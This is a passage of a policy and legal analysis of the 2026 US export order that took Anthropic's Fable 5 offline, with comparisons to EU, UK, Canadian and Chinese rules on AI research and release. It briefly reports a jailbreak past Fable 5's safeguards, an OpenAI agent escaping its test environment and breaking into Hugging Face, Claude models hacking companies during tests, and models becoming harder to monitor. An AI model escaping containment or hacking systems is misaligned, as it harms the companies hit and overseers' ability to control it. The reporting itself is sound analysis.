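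The letter cited two legal grounds. One comes from a statute on emerging technology and the other from a regulation on foreign military intelligence.

### The emerging technology statute

The first ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The Secretary can start with temporary controls, such as telling a company that it needs a licence. Congress therefore expected the department to use letters of this kind.

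But the Secretary can control only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", according to the text on FindLaw. Subsection (a) sets up an interagency process to identify it. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American developers, and whether controls would stop the technology from spreading. The process must also include a public comment period.

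The three days between the launch and the letter were far too short for this. Kessler answered that "is-informed" letters don't need interagency review. That may be correct about letters in general, but it doesn't address the identification that this statute requires first.

An interim control letter could be useful after the agencies had identified a technology, while BIS was drafting the permanent rule. That reading fits the wording better than the government's possible argument that an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait for the full process. The government would have a stronger case if the agencies had already identified a broader category that included these models, but the letter apparently didn't rely on one.

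The statute also forbids the Secretary from using this power on anything described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which protects the exchange of "informational materials". Section 4817 applies this protection to controls on emerging technology, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as a limit on sanctions law that the export regulations lack. If a court decided that Fable 5's answers were informational materials, the first ground might fail even if the agencies had followed every step. The argument is much stronger when the answer is a page of legal drafting than when it is working attack code.

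### The military intelligence rule

The second ground, 15 CFR 744.22, is part of the Export Administration Regulations and avoids the problem of identification. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to require a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the regulations, but only if the bureau finds an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military intelligence service, or a military intelligence use, in certain countries. The rule covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and a group of heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea.

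BIS could base this finding on either a military intelligence *use* or a military intelligence *user*. For a use, it would have to connect the model with the development or operation of particular military items, such as those on the US Munitions List. The letter named no such use. For a user, it would be enough that an agency such as Russia's GRU might get access. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern a factual basis.

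A worldwide licence requirement is harder to justify. The rule covers diversion as well as direct exports to the named countries, so BIS could require a licence for a Canadian reseller it suspected of passing accounts to the GRU. But the June letter applied equally to a hospital in Toronto, a student in Nairobi and Anthropic's own German engineers.

The government's best argument is that it couldn't separate safe foreign users from dangerous ones. A Russian officer can use a stolen login or an account in another country, and Anthropic admitted that it couldn't verify nationality. But the officer could also use a stolen American login, and the letter didn't require a licence for Americans. The phrase "specific exports" also suggests that BIS should pick out some transactions, but the letter covered every export of two products. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a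 worldwide licence requirement.

This rule concerns enemy intelligence services, and BIS reviews applications under it with a presumption of denial. A Canadian law firm applying for a licence would therefore have started at a disadvantage.

### Is a model "technology"?

Both grounds depend on how a model is classified. The emerging technology statute covers only technology. The military intelligence rule covers any item subject to the regulations, including software, but the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code. If BIS had treated Fable 5 as compiled software, it would have had trouble controlling foreigners' use of the model inside the United States.

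The regulations define technology as information for developing, producing or using some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified that other item, and that the word "models" has been in the definition since at least 1996.

Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the clearest fit for export controls, since they are the technology itself. The earlier control-list entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, also classified them as technology. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Those employees may include the people best able to fix a jailbreak. The government seems to have recognised this, because its second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, even though the requirement probably had its strongest legal basis when applied to some of them.

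A model's individual answers could also count as technology. If a model gives a user an unpublished manufacturing technique that appears on the control list, that answer might well be a controlled export, whether or not the model itself is controlled. Rozenshtein thinks this reasoning arguably extends to answers that help someone develop or use equipment for cyberattacks. The Harvard essay objects that the letter imposed a licence requirement on the models and didn't mention particular answers. A rule against exporting certain answers would also allow Fable 5 to keep handling harmless requests from people abroad, such as translating recipes.

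### Is answering a prompt an export?

BIS had addressed similar questions in three advisory opinions on cloud computing. The first placed rented computing capacity outside the regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). According to DeButts (2014), this applies only if the provider doesn't itself export controlled software or technology.

The second opinion, from 2011, covered the provider's own foreign administrators. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS decided that they could maintain the computers without a deemed export licence because the provider wasn't exporting anything.

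The 2014 opinion is the closest to Anthropic's case. It dealt with an online shop whose customers used all of a program's features in the cloud without downloading it. Morgan Lewis (2014) says the opinion reaffirmed that purely cloud-based services are generally outside export control, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

Fable 5's users are in much the same position. They send a prompt and get an answer, but they never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Harvard essay adds that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it reveals nothing. On this view, Anthropic doesn't export its model by letting foreign users prompt it.

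The restaurant comparison is weaker than it looks because a competitor can copy many of a model's abilities through distillation, by sending it millions of prompts and training a new model on the answers. A restaurant's customers can't usually reconstruct a recipe, even by ordering 10 million meals. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers distill its models. The government could argue that access amounts to release if repeated access transfers the model's abilities.

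The Harvard essay responds with the example of compiled object code. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a deemed export. This argument works well for ordinary users. A company that knowingly sold millions of answers to a rival for training would be a harder case, but a licence requirement for bulk customers could deal with that without affecting someone who asks one question.

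Congress also seems to have doubted that BIS had this power, since the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, though he doubted that remote use was an export and wrote before the letter's text became public.

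The Harvard essay considers whether the Treasury could have acted instead. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but sanctions law has its own protection for informational materials and no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The government therefore had no obviously better tool for stopping a hosted model quickly.

### An export order about safeguards

Export officers normally ask what an item is and who will receive it. The events of June began with a security review question, whether someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards and misuse it. Amazon reported a jailbreak, officials wanted Anthropic to fix it, and the company trained a new classifier before the licence requirement ended. In the second letter, Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" but justified the exemption by finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place.

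The order restricted access by nationality, but people of any nationality could use the jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied by blocking foreign persons and keeping Fable 5 online for Americans. An American criminal could then have used the jailbreak while a British hospital lost its access. The order stopped misuse by Americans only because Anthropic couldn't check nationality and so took the model offline for everyone. Axios reports that Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, so the main legal change was for allies and for foreigners living in the United States.

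A security review would probably have led to a different outcome. The reviewer could have asked Anthropic to block the technique, temporarily widen the classifiers, or disable cybersecurity tasks for all users while it worked on a fix. Each measure would have applied to Americans too and left scientists and translators with a working model.

Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, IAPP reports. Many worried about defenders, who had lost tools for finding flaws in their own systems. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

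### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting and managing lawsuits, filed a court challenge to the order in Washington on 23 June. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion had a contract for Fable 5 and was building the model into its products, partly with Canadian developers working from Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

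Legion argues that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model and that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also makes the argument about informational materials. Companies rarely win cases like this. *Out of Control*, a law journal article on an earlier expansion of American export rules, calls court challenges "relative long shots" because judges defer heavily to national security claims. Because the 2018 act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, Legion has to show that the department went beyond the statute or the Constitution.

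No ruling or dismissal appears to have been reported. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that a court has nothing left to vacate. Legion could reply that the withdrawal was voluntary and that Lutnick explicitly kept the power to reimpose the controls. Courts sometimes continue a case for that reason, but they often prefer to avoid a difficult question once the immediate harm has ended. The legal theory behind the June letter could therefore remain untested until BIS uses it again.

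### Licensing or an emergency power?

Critics argue that the order turned the government's voluntary framework into a licensing system. The Center for American Progress points out that Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing, but that the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement ten days later. When officials asked OpenAI later that month to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the company had just seen what could happen if it refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had reached the same conclusion right after the shutdown.

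Some of the critics' best evidence comes from officials. One official told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration. Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the executive order's process.

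There is also a serious case for an emergency power. The executive order gave officials no way to stop a model that was already public, and they believed that a jailbreak had given millions of people access to its most dangerous abilities. A process with a comment period would have been too slow that Friday. Because Anthropic hosted the model, the government could reverse its decision once it knew more. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

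Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party two days before the letter. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company objected that the June order had no transparent process or agreed technical facts behind it.

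The worry about favouritism is plausible. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk after it refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the export order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In August, a judge in California found that the Pentagon's label was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. In September, however, a divided appeals court in Washington found the Pentagon justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither court decided why Lutnick sent the June letter.

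An emergency better explains what the government did on the first evening than what it did afterwards. The government could have issued a temporary stop that expired after a few days unless it produced evidence. Instead, the licence requirement ran "until further notice" and ended with promises about models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Those promises and Kessler's warning give officials much of the influence that a licensing agency has.

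Still, developers can legally launch a model without asking the government, whose threat rests on a doubtful reading of export law. A company might defeat the threat in court, but it may not want to spend months offline waiting for a ruling, especially if it is about to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing such a sale.

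Under a formal licensing system, developers would at least know what they had to prove. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under one of its temporary codes. Other developers could then check their own models before launch, though BIS would still have to explain why answering a prompt counts as an export.

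## How the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and China divide the work

American officials used export law in June 2026 because they had no better way to stop a hosted model quickly. The European Commission has a better way, because its AI Office can demand changes to a general-purpose model, fine the developer and restrict the model's sale in Europe, regardless of who uses it. The 27 member states issue export licences, and they look mainly at control lists, destinations and end uses.

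Britain, Canada and China divide the work differently from the European Union. None of the four has an export exemption as broad as the American one for work that a team intends to publish but has not yet published.

### Export lists and publication in the European Union

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) controls exports of the items listed in its Annex I, whose ten categories range from nuclear materials to aerospace and include one for computers but none for AI. *Export Controls Policy* (O'Sullivan, 2025), from the South East Technological University in Ireland, gives examples of research that could still need a licence, including camera sensors for surveying crops and a scientific submarine that collects data by itself. Control often depends on performance, so a basic version of a device may not need a licence even if a better one does.

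The list is most likely to affect AI teams through devices like these or through its entries on "intrusion software", which cover some technology for developing programs that get past a computer's defences. The university model that finds flaws in source code is close to falling under those entries. An exception for disclosing vulnerabilities would probably let the team warn the software's maintainers, but it's less clear that the exception covers posting the whole model.

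Each member state runs its own licensing. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a state may also ban exports of items not listed in Annex I, or require a license for them, for reasons of public security. A government worried about particular model weights could therefore restrict their export without waiting for them to be added to the list.

The regulation exempts basic scientific research and technology already in the public domain, much as the Wassenaar lists do. It doesn't exempt the act of publishing, and O'Sullivan's policy warns staff that the intention to publish isn't exempt either. An American team can usually post listed navigation code without a licence, but an Irish team may have to apply for one before posting the same code. The Irish university decides case by case what counts as basic research, considering the technology readiness level and the share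 of funding from industry.

The Dutch government applied this rule in 2012 to Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam. His team had found mutations that let the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. The American government's biosecurity advisers eventually backed publication of a revised paper, but the Dutch government still required an export licence before publication. Fouchier applied under protest and got it. A Dutch court later agreed with the government that the work wasn't basic research, but an appeal court set that judgment aside without settling the question.

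Annex I determines what needs a licence, but it doesn't rank research by risk. The closest the EU has to such a ranking is a Commission recommendation of October 2023, which lists ten critical technology areas and puts AI among the four with the most sensitive and immediate risks. Its AI entry includes cloud computing, data analytics, computer vision and language processing. In May 2024 the member states adopted a recommendation that universities and funders weigh the research field, the partner and the partner's country when assessing research security, and apply the same method to every country. The Commission has since announced plans for a European centre of expertise on research security.

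None of this is binding. The European Commission's (2021) recommendation on compliance programmes for dual-use research is also voluntary and leaves researchers responsible for obeying the law. A French laboratory and a Polish one can therefore treat the same AI project differently, whereas two American national laboratories at least start from the same Risk Matrix.

### The AI Act's research exemption

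The EU reviews AI for harm mostly under the AI Act. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly and can request documents, run evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in ECCN 4E091, the former American export control entry for model weights. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, but they don't need the AI Office's approval before a launch. The Next Web reports that the office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to several of the models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

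The EU AI Act has two research exemptions in *Article 2*. One of them, paragraph 6, excludes models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university model that predicts protein shapes for other scientists could qualify, but a commercial chatbot couldn't, even if its maker also learns from it.

Paragraph 8 matters more to companies because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system enters service, even if the company plans to sell the result. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The EU AI Act's *Recital 25* justifies the exclusion as a way to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

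The American fundamental research exclusion depends on an intention to publish, while Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act protects work only until the developer makes it available. Posting weights can therefore take an American company's model out of export law but bring a European company's model under the AI Act. A university that gives a model away might still be exempt, because the Act refers to supplying a model in the course of commercial activity. Open-source status provides only partial relief, because developers of the most capable open models still have systemic-risk duties.

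The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A missile's targeting system would therefore need an export licence but no AI Act review, while a general language model would usually need the review but no licence. The export office and the AI Office seldom examine the same model, so they have few chances to disagree. If they did disagree, approval from one wouldn't bind the other.

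### Whether the exemption covers the 2026 escapes

The AI Act's first big dispute is about testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Anthropic announced days later that Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agent escaped an isolated test environment, whereas Reuters says Anthropic's disclosure concerned a misconfiguration.

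Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, said of the escape to The Next Web, "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and used them that month to demand information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

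According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Office asked for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

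Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers any of this. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell also thinks it is a stretch to say that an agent was "put into service" because it escaped. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

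Scannell has the stronger argument about the tests themselves. Paragraph 8 depends on whether a model was on the market or a system was in service, not on where the damage occurred. The exception for real-world testing doesn't help the Commission much either, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned to test an agent on Hugging Face's servers. The virus comparison also weakens the Commission's case, because biosafety rules apply inside the laboratory from the first day and the AI Act does not.

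But the Commission can also act without regulating the test. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo written before the incidents, points out that developers of covered models have duties before launch too. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, they should manage systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle, including development. If a company sells a model in Europe, the AI Office can ask whether the company assessed that model's risks properly, and an escape during testing would be good evidence that it hadn't. This works only if the company put the escaped model, or a closely related one, on the market.

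Pistillo also argues that a company's own use of a model, for instance to write its code, may count as putting a system into service. The exemption would then cover research and testing before internal use begins, but not the use itself, unless the system serves only scientific research. This argument would matter if an agent caused damage while doing ordinary work for staff, but it is less useful for agents that were taking a test.

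Stanciuc (2026) suggests in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission may choose the risk-assessment route. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not accused either company of breaking the law. Even if the Commission loses the argument over the exemption, other EU law would still apply to an escaped agent, because paragraph 8 requires research and testing to respect it.

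### The United Kingdom

British export officers use the UK Strategic Export Control Lists, which share most of their dual-use entries with the EU's list and exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Universities do much of the classifying themselves, and the University of Cambridge's *Export Control Classification Guidance* (2025) shows that classification can begin long before they ship anything.

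The head of a research group is responsible. If export control could apply to the group's work, the head must classify it at the start of any activity that might lead to an export, when a project changes in a way that makes an export more likely, and again on deciding to export. The procedure is short:

1. Establish whether the developers designed the item, software or technology specifically for military use.
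2. Find out whether it came from the United States, and if so get its American classification number.
3. Search the British control lists.
4. Record the result on the university's form, and classify again if the project changes direction.

Cambridge recommends extra checks in high-risk fields, for example when a group creates or receives something with possible military use, even if it doesn't plan to export it. Its list of these fields includes autonomous vehicles, sensors and information technology, though it doesn't name AI. A group training a model to steer drones would therefore be wise to classify the model when it first works, rather than when a colleague abroad asks for a copy.

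One of the university's case studies could easily apply to an AI paper. A researcher contributes controlled information to a British collaboration that is preparing a publication, and someone at an overseas university joins halfway through to analyse the data. Although the overseas university is low risk, sending the data there is still an export and may need a licence. In the United States, the plan to publish would usually make a licence unnecessary.

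Britain has no general equivalent of the deemed export. Cambridge's guidance covers items leaving the country, as well as transfers inside it, including teaching, that would help a weapons of mass destruction programme abroad. Explaining listed source code to a foreign student in Cambridge would not normally be covered. The government instead vets many foreign postgraduates and researchers before they arrive, through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which covers subjects relevant to weapons and military technology.

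The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lists 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, in which buyers must notify the government of certain company acquisitions. Ministers can also review deals over intellectual property. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company because the technology had potential military uses. They could weigh the technology, the recipient and the possible harm together, which an export officer working from a list often can't.

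The AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, separately tests models by agreement with developers, but it doesn't license releases. It could not stop the launch of Anthropic's Fable 5, even though its testers had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. British export law gave nobody else a reason to review an American model that people in Britain only used online. As worded, the American order issued three days after the launch would have required a licence for nearly all of the institute's staff, because they aren't American.

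Government testing has its own risks. Reuters reports that agents were involved in a security incident during an evaluation by AISI, the British institute. AISI had permitted internet access under its standard testing procedures, so the agents had not broken out of containment.

### Canada

Canada applies its main research-security list when researchers apply for federal grants. Under the *Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern*, which took effect in May 2024, the federal granting agencies refuse an application if the project aims to advance a sensitive technology and a researcher on it is currently affiliated with, or receives support from, an institution on the published list. That list began with about 100 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, most of which had military or security links.

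Canada lists 11 sensitive research areas. One is AI and big data, which covers AI chips, computer vision, data science, digital twins (virtual copies of physical objects or processes), machine learning and language processing. The list doesn't grade topics, so an early idea can fall under it as easily as a working prototype.

Such a broad entry would cover much of the research at a modern university if it applied to everyone who used AI. The policy avoids this by applying only to projects that advance the technology. Using an existing vision model to count cells doesn't advance computer vision, but designing a better model does, even if the team only wants it for counting cells. The American Risk Matrix would probably rate both projects green if the cell data were green, because it rates most AI by the field it's used in.

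Canada's test also differs from the American one in ignoring citizenship, while the Energy Department gives extra scrutiny to citizens of five countries. The Canadian policy considers ties to listed institutions, so a visiting post at one bars even a Canadian from a sensitive project, while a Chinese citizen with no such ties can join. A researcher can become eligible by giving up the post before applying. The Canadian test is fairer to individuals, but it relies on researchers to declare their ties honestly, and the agencies can check only some of the declarations.

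The policy has no exemption for research that an applicant intends to publish. Export control is handled separately by Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, which issues permits for items on the Export Control List, with the usual exemptions for basic research and public information. A team that lost its grant over an affiliation could therefore still be free to put the same model online if it found other funding, while a team with no affiliations could get its grant and still need a permit to send its code abroad.

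Neither process assesses whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The government set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, the same abbreviation as the American testing body's) in November 2024 to study such risks. The institute funds and carries out research but doesn't approve releases. If its researchers found a model dangerous, they could publish the finding or warn the developer, but the granting agencies' policy wouldn't let them block its release.

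### China

China's *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* lists prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted technologies, which need approval. An exporter of a restricted technology applies to the commerce authorities, who review the trade side while the science authorities review the technology. The exporter needs a letter of intent before starting substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, and then a licence for the signed contract.

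The AI entries in China's export-control catalogue mostly date from August 2020 and cover particular commercial uses. They restrict the export of speech recognition and other voice interfaces, automatic exam marking, and technology that recommends content by analysing users' data. The entry on recommendation technology appeared a few weeks after President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and it gave Beijing a say over the export of TikTok's algorithm. The July 2025 revision added technology for making battery materials, but no entry for general language models or their weights.

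Chinese officials have used these rules as leverage over deals. When the United States and China reached a framework agreement on TikTok in September 2025, Chinese officials said that it included a licence for the algorithm and that they would review the technology export. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded in China and since moved to Singapore, complied with the rules on exporting technology. The ministry is evidently as willing to examine the movement of engineers and know-how abroad as the sale of a file.

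The catalogue has not stopped Chinese developers from posting leading open-weight models, including GLM 5.3. The rules on technology exports cover transfers through trade, investment and cooperation, and a free upload doesn't fit neatly under any of these. As in the United States, a private deal can need approval while a public release goes ahead without it. Beijing could change that by adding an entry to the catalogue, and there is a precedent in rare-earth technology. In a notice of October 2025, the commerce ministry exempted basic research and information already in the public domain, but threatened penalties for anyone who made other controlled rare-earth technology public without permission. The ministry suspended the notice a month later as part of a trade truce.

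China reviews generative AI for harm separately from its export controls. Companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment covers forbidden political content as well as dangers that foreign reviewers would recognise. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can experiment without this review, and a model meant only for foreign users could also avoid it.

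Research in China can also need an ethics review before it starts. Under measures in force since December 2023, outside experts must also review some AI projects a second time, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health. This is closer to the American biology review than anything the EU, the UK or Canada has for AI in general, because the committee sees the plan while the team can still change it.

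### Where grading and harm review meet

| | European Union | United Kingdom | Canada | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How authorities list or grade research | Annex I for exports; ten critical technology areas in a non-binding list | Strategic Export Control Lists; 17 sensitive sectors for acquisitions | 11 sensitive research areas for grants; Export Control List | Prohibited and restricted levels in the catalogue; a separate dual-use list |
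| What exempts open research | Basic research and public information, but not the act of publishing; the AI Act exempts work before market release | Basic research and public information | The same for exports; nothing in the grant policy | No clear exemption in the catalogue; AI rules exempt work not offered to the Chinese public |
| Who reviews for harm | The AI Office | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | No body with power over releases; the Canadian AI Safety Institute does research | The Cyberspace Administration; ethics committees |
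| What happens if they disagree | Each decision stands on its own | An export refusal binds; the institute's findings don't | A grant refusal doesn't stop a release | The developer needs every approval that applies |

The EU and Canada separate grading from harm review the most. In the EU, different levels of government handle the two tasks. In Canada, the list controls grants, but nobody has the power to review a release for harm. This separation does less damage in the EU because the harm reviewer there can act alone.

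Britain usually handles export controls and security reviews separately, but ministers can consider both when they examine a deal, as they did with Manchester's sensor. They can use that power only when there is a buyer or licensee, so it is of little use when a team releases model weights to everyone. China comes closest to combining the two. Its science authorities have a role in both technology export and research ethics, and one approval doesn't exempt a developer from needing another. But the officials who license exports and those who assess public AI services still follow separate procedures, and a model released only abroad may not be reviewed by either.

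## What falls between the processes, and how the gaps are addressed

An American research team can satisfy every reviewer described so far and still release something dangerous, because each reviewer checks for different things and nobody has to consider the release as a whole. A hypothetical project shows how this could happen.

Suppose an Energy Department laboratory and a university build a model that designs proteins. Given a target, such as a patch on the surface of a flu virus, the model proposes proteins that should bind to it. Some of these could become antiviral drugs. The team wants to release a paper, the code, the model's weights and a dataset of 60,000 measurements. To make the dataset, the university's biologists altered a viral surface protein one amino acid at a time and measured how tightly each version bound to a receptor on human cells. They worked with the isolated protein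 and never handled a live virus.

Vaccine designers want to know which mutations help a virus bind more tightly to cells, because natural strains may acquire them. Someone trying to make a virus more infectious would want the same information.

### One release through every American process

The laboratory grades the project first. In the Risk Matrix, the Department of Energy lists AI-accelerated vaccine and antiviral discovery as green, with generative molecule design as an example. The code implements a green method, so it is green too. The dataset is probably green if the funding agreement makes it open. The same measurements would probably be yellow, a more sensitive grade, if the team had planned to keep them proprietary, because the matrix gives that grade to proprietary datasets used to develop medical countermeasures.

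A postdoctoral researcher on the project has written a set of tests to find out whether the model can help design something harmful. The department grades risk benchmarks yellow, so the laboratory formally has to be more careful with the safety tests than with the model.

The university handles the biology review. The biologists state in writing that their experiments aren't dangerous gain-of-function research. This is defensible because they had no virus that could become more transmissible. The biology policy exempts the modelling because it is purely computational.

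When the work is finished, the laboratory checks it for inventions, personal information, export-controlled details and other protected content, and finds nothing to withhold. The export officer confirms that the team accepted no restrictions on publication, so anything the team posts publicly falls outside the export regulations. The June 2026 executive order deals with cyber capabilities, which a protein model doesn't have. CAISI has no testing agreement with either institution.

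| Output | Laboratory grading and release review | Export control | Biology review | AI model review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | The laboratory can hold it to protect inventions or restricted content | BIS has no ground to stop open publication | The funding agency can set conditions on the experiments behind it | Doesn't apply |
| Code | The laboratory can hold it if it contains protected content | BIS can require a licence for some unpublished code, but not for public code | Exempt as computational work | Doesn't apply |
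| Dataset | The laboratory can hold it for protected content or a red grade | BIS can require a licence for some unpublished data, but not for public data | The agency can limit sharing if the experiments need a risk plan | Doesn't apply |
| Weights | The laboratory can hold them for protected content, once it decides whether they count as software or data | BIS can require a licence for some private recipients, but not for public posting | Exempt as computational work | Voluntary and focused on cyber capabilities; officials can't refuse a release |

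If a model's weights could help someone make a virus more infectious, none of these processes gives an official clear grounds to block their release for that reason. The laboratory's check for information related to nonproliferation comes closest, but it doesn't require anyone to test the model. The scientists, their managers, the journal's editor or the hosting site could still refuse to take part in the release, though no rule requires them to look into the risk.

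The laboratory's review also binds only the laboratory. If its reviewer held back the weights, the university could post its own copy unless the two had agreed otherwise. An agreement that let the laboratory block the university's publications would count as a publication restriction and could bring the unpublished work under export control.

### Grades measure competitive value

The Department of Energy asks graders to assess competitiveness, so they are right to grade the protein model green even though it could do harm, and unreleased crop lines red even though they threaten no lives. 3D-printed food can likewise turn yellow once a laboratory is close to a commercial product. The danger is that a busy manager will take a green grade to mean that the research is safe.

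The department plans to revise the matrix every year and consider adding new fields each time. Revision can correct a grade that undervalues a technology, but it can't close this gap, because even an accurate grade of competitive value doesn't measure harm.

The committee could go further and make harmful topics red, but this would be a poor fix. An Iranian chemist on the protein team would need an Under Secretary's approval to see weights that the laboratory could post publicly a few months later.

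A separate harm mark beside the colour grade would work better. A green project with this mark would go to a biosecurity specialist before release, but its staffing rules would stay the same. The bioscience tables already flag some AI work with "significant dual-use applications", so graders have some practice recognising it. They would still need a short list of warning signs, because without one they might mark too many biology projects.

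### A model can outgrow its grade

The laboratory graded the protein project in its first year, before there was a model to examine. Suppose that in the third year the trained model turns out to predict which combinations of mutations would let a virus escape every known antibody, although the dataset contained only single mutations. The department asks its researchers to watch for such emergent capabilities but doesn't require a check at any set point.

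The battery section of the matrix has a better system, in which graders compare new batteries with the Department of Energy's figures for the performance of the best commercial cells. The thresholds stay the same but the figures are updated each year, so a battery that looked remarkable in 2024 may be ordinary by 2027. Laboratories that share a project are supposed to agree on its colours each summer, when they plan the next year's work.

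An AI version could compare each new model with the best one already available to download. The comparison would have to happen at the end of training rather than every summer, because a model can go from training to release within months. It would take a few days of testing, plus the work of writing the tests. Laboratories might also be slow to share those tests with one another, since risk benchmarks are rated yellow.

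Someone also has to act on a surprising result. The department could extend the biology policy's stop-and-report rule to models and pause the release, but it would have to define a dangerous result precisely enough that teams didn't report every unusual protein.

BIS can temporarily control technology that becomes important before the export control list has an entry for it. It assigns the item a code from the 0Y521 series, in which a letter for the product group replaces the Y, so 0D521 covers software and 0E521 covers technology. The Defense and State departments must agree, and the item must either give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or warrant control for foreign policy reasons. The control lasts a year. BIS can renew it, normally no more than twice and only if the government has proposed a matching control to partner countries.

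BIS has already used the series for AI. In January 2020 it created a 0D521 entry for software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar data. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada. The entry was very narrow, covering only programs that combined four functions, including a graphical interface for marking examples of the object.

A temporary code has advantages over the letter that BIS sent to Anthropic in June 2026. BIS has to publish the entry, it applies to every developer with a matching product, and it expires unless officials renew it. BIS could, for example, write an entry that covers models based on their measured ability to design viral proteins.

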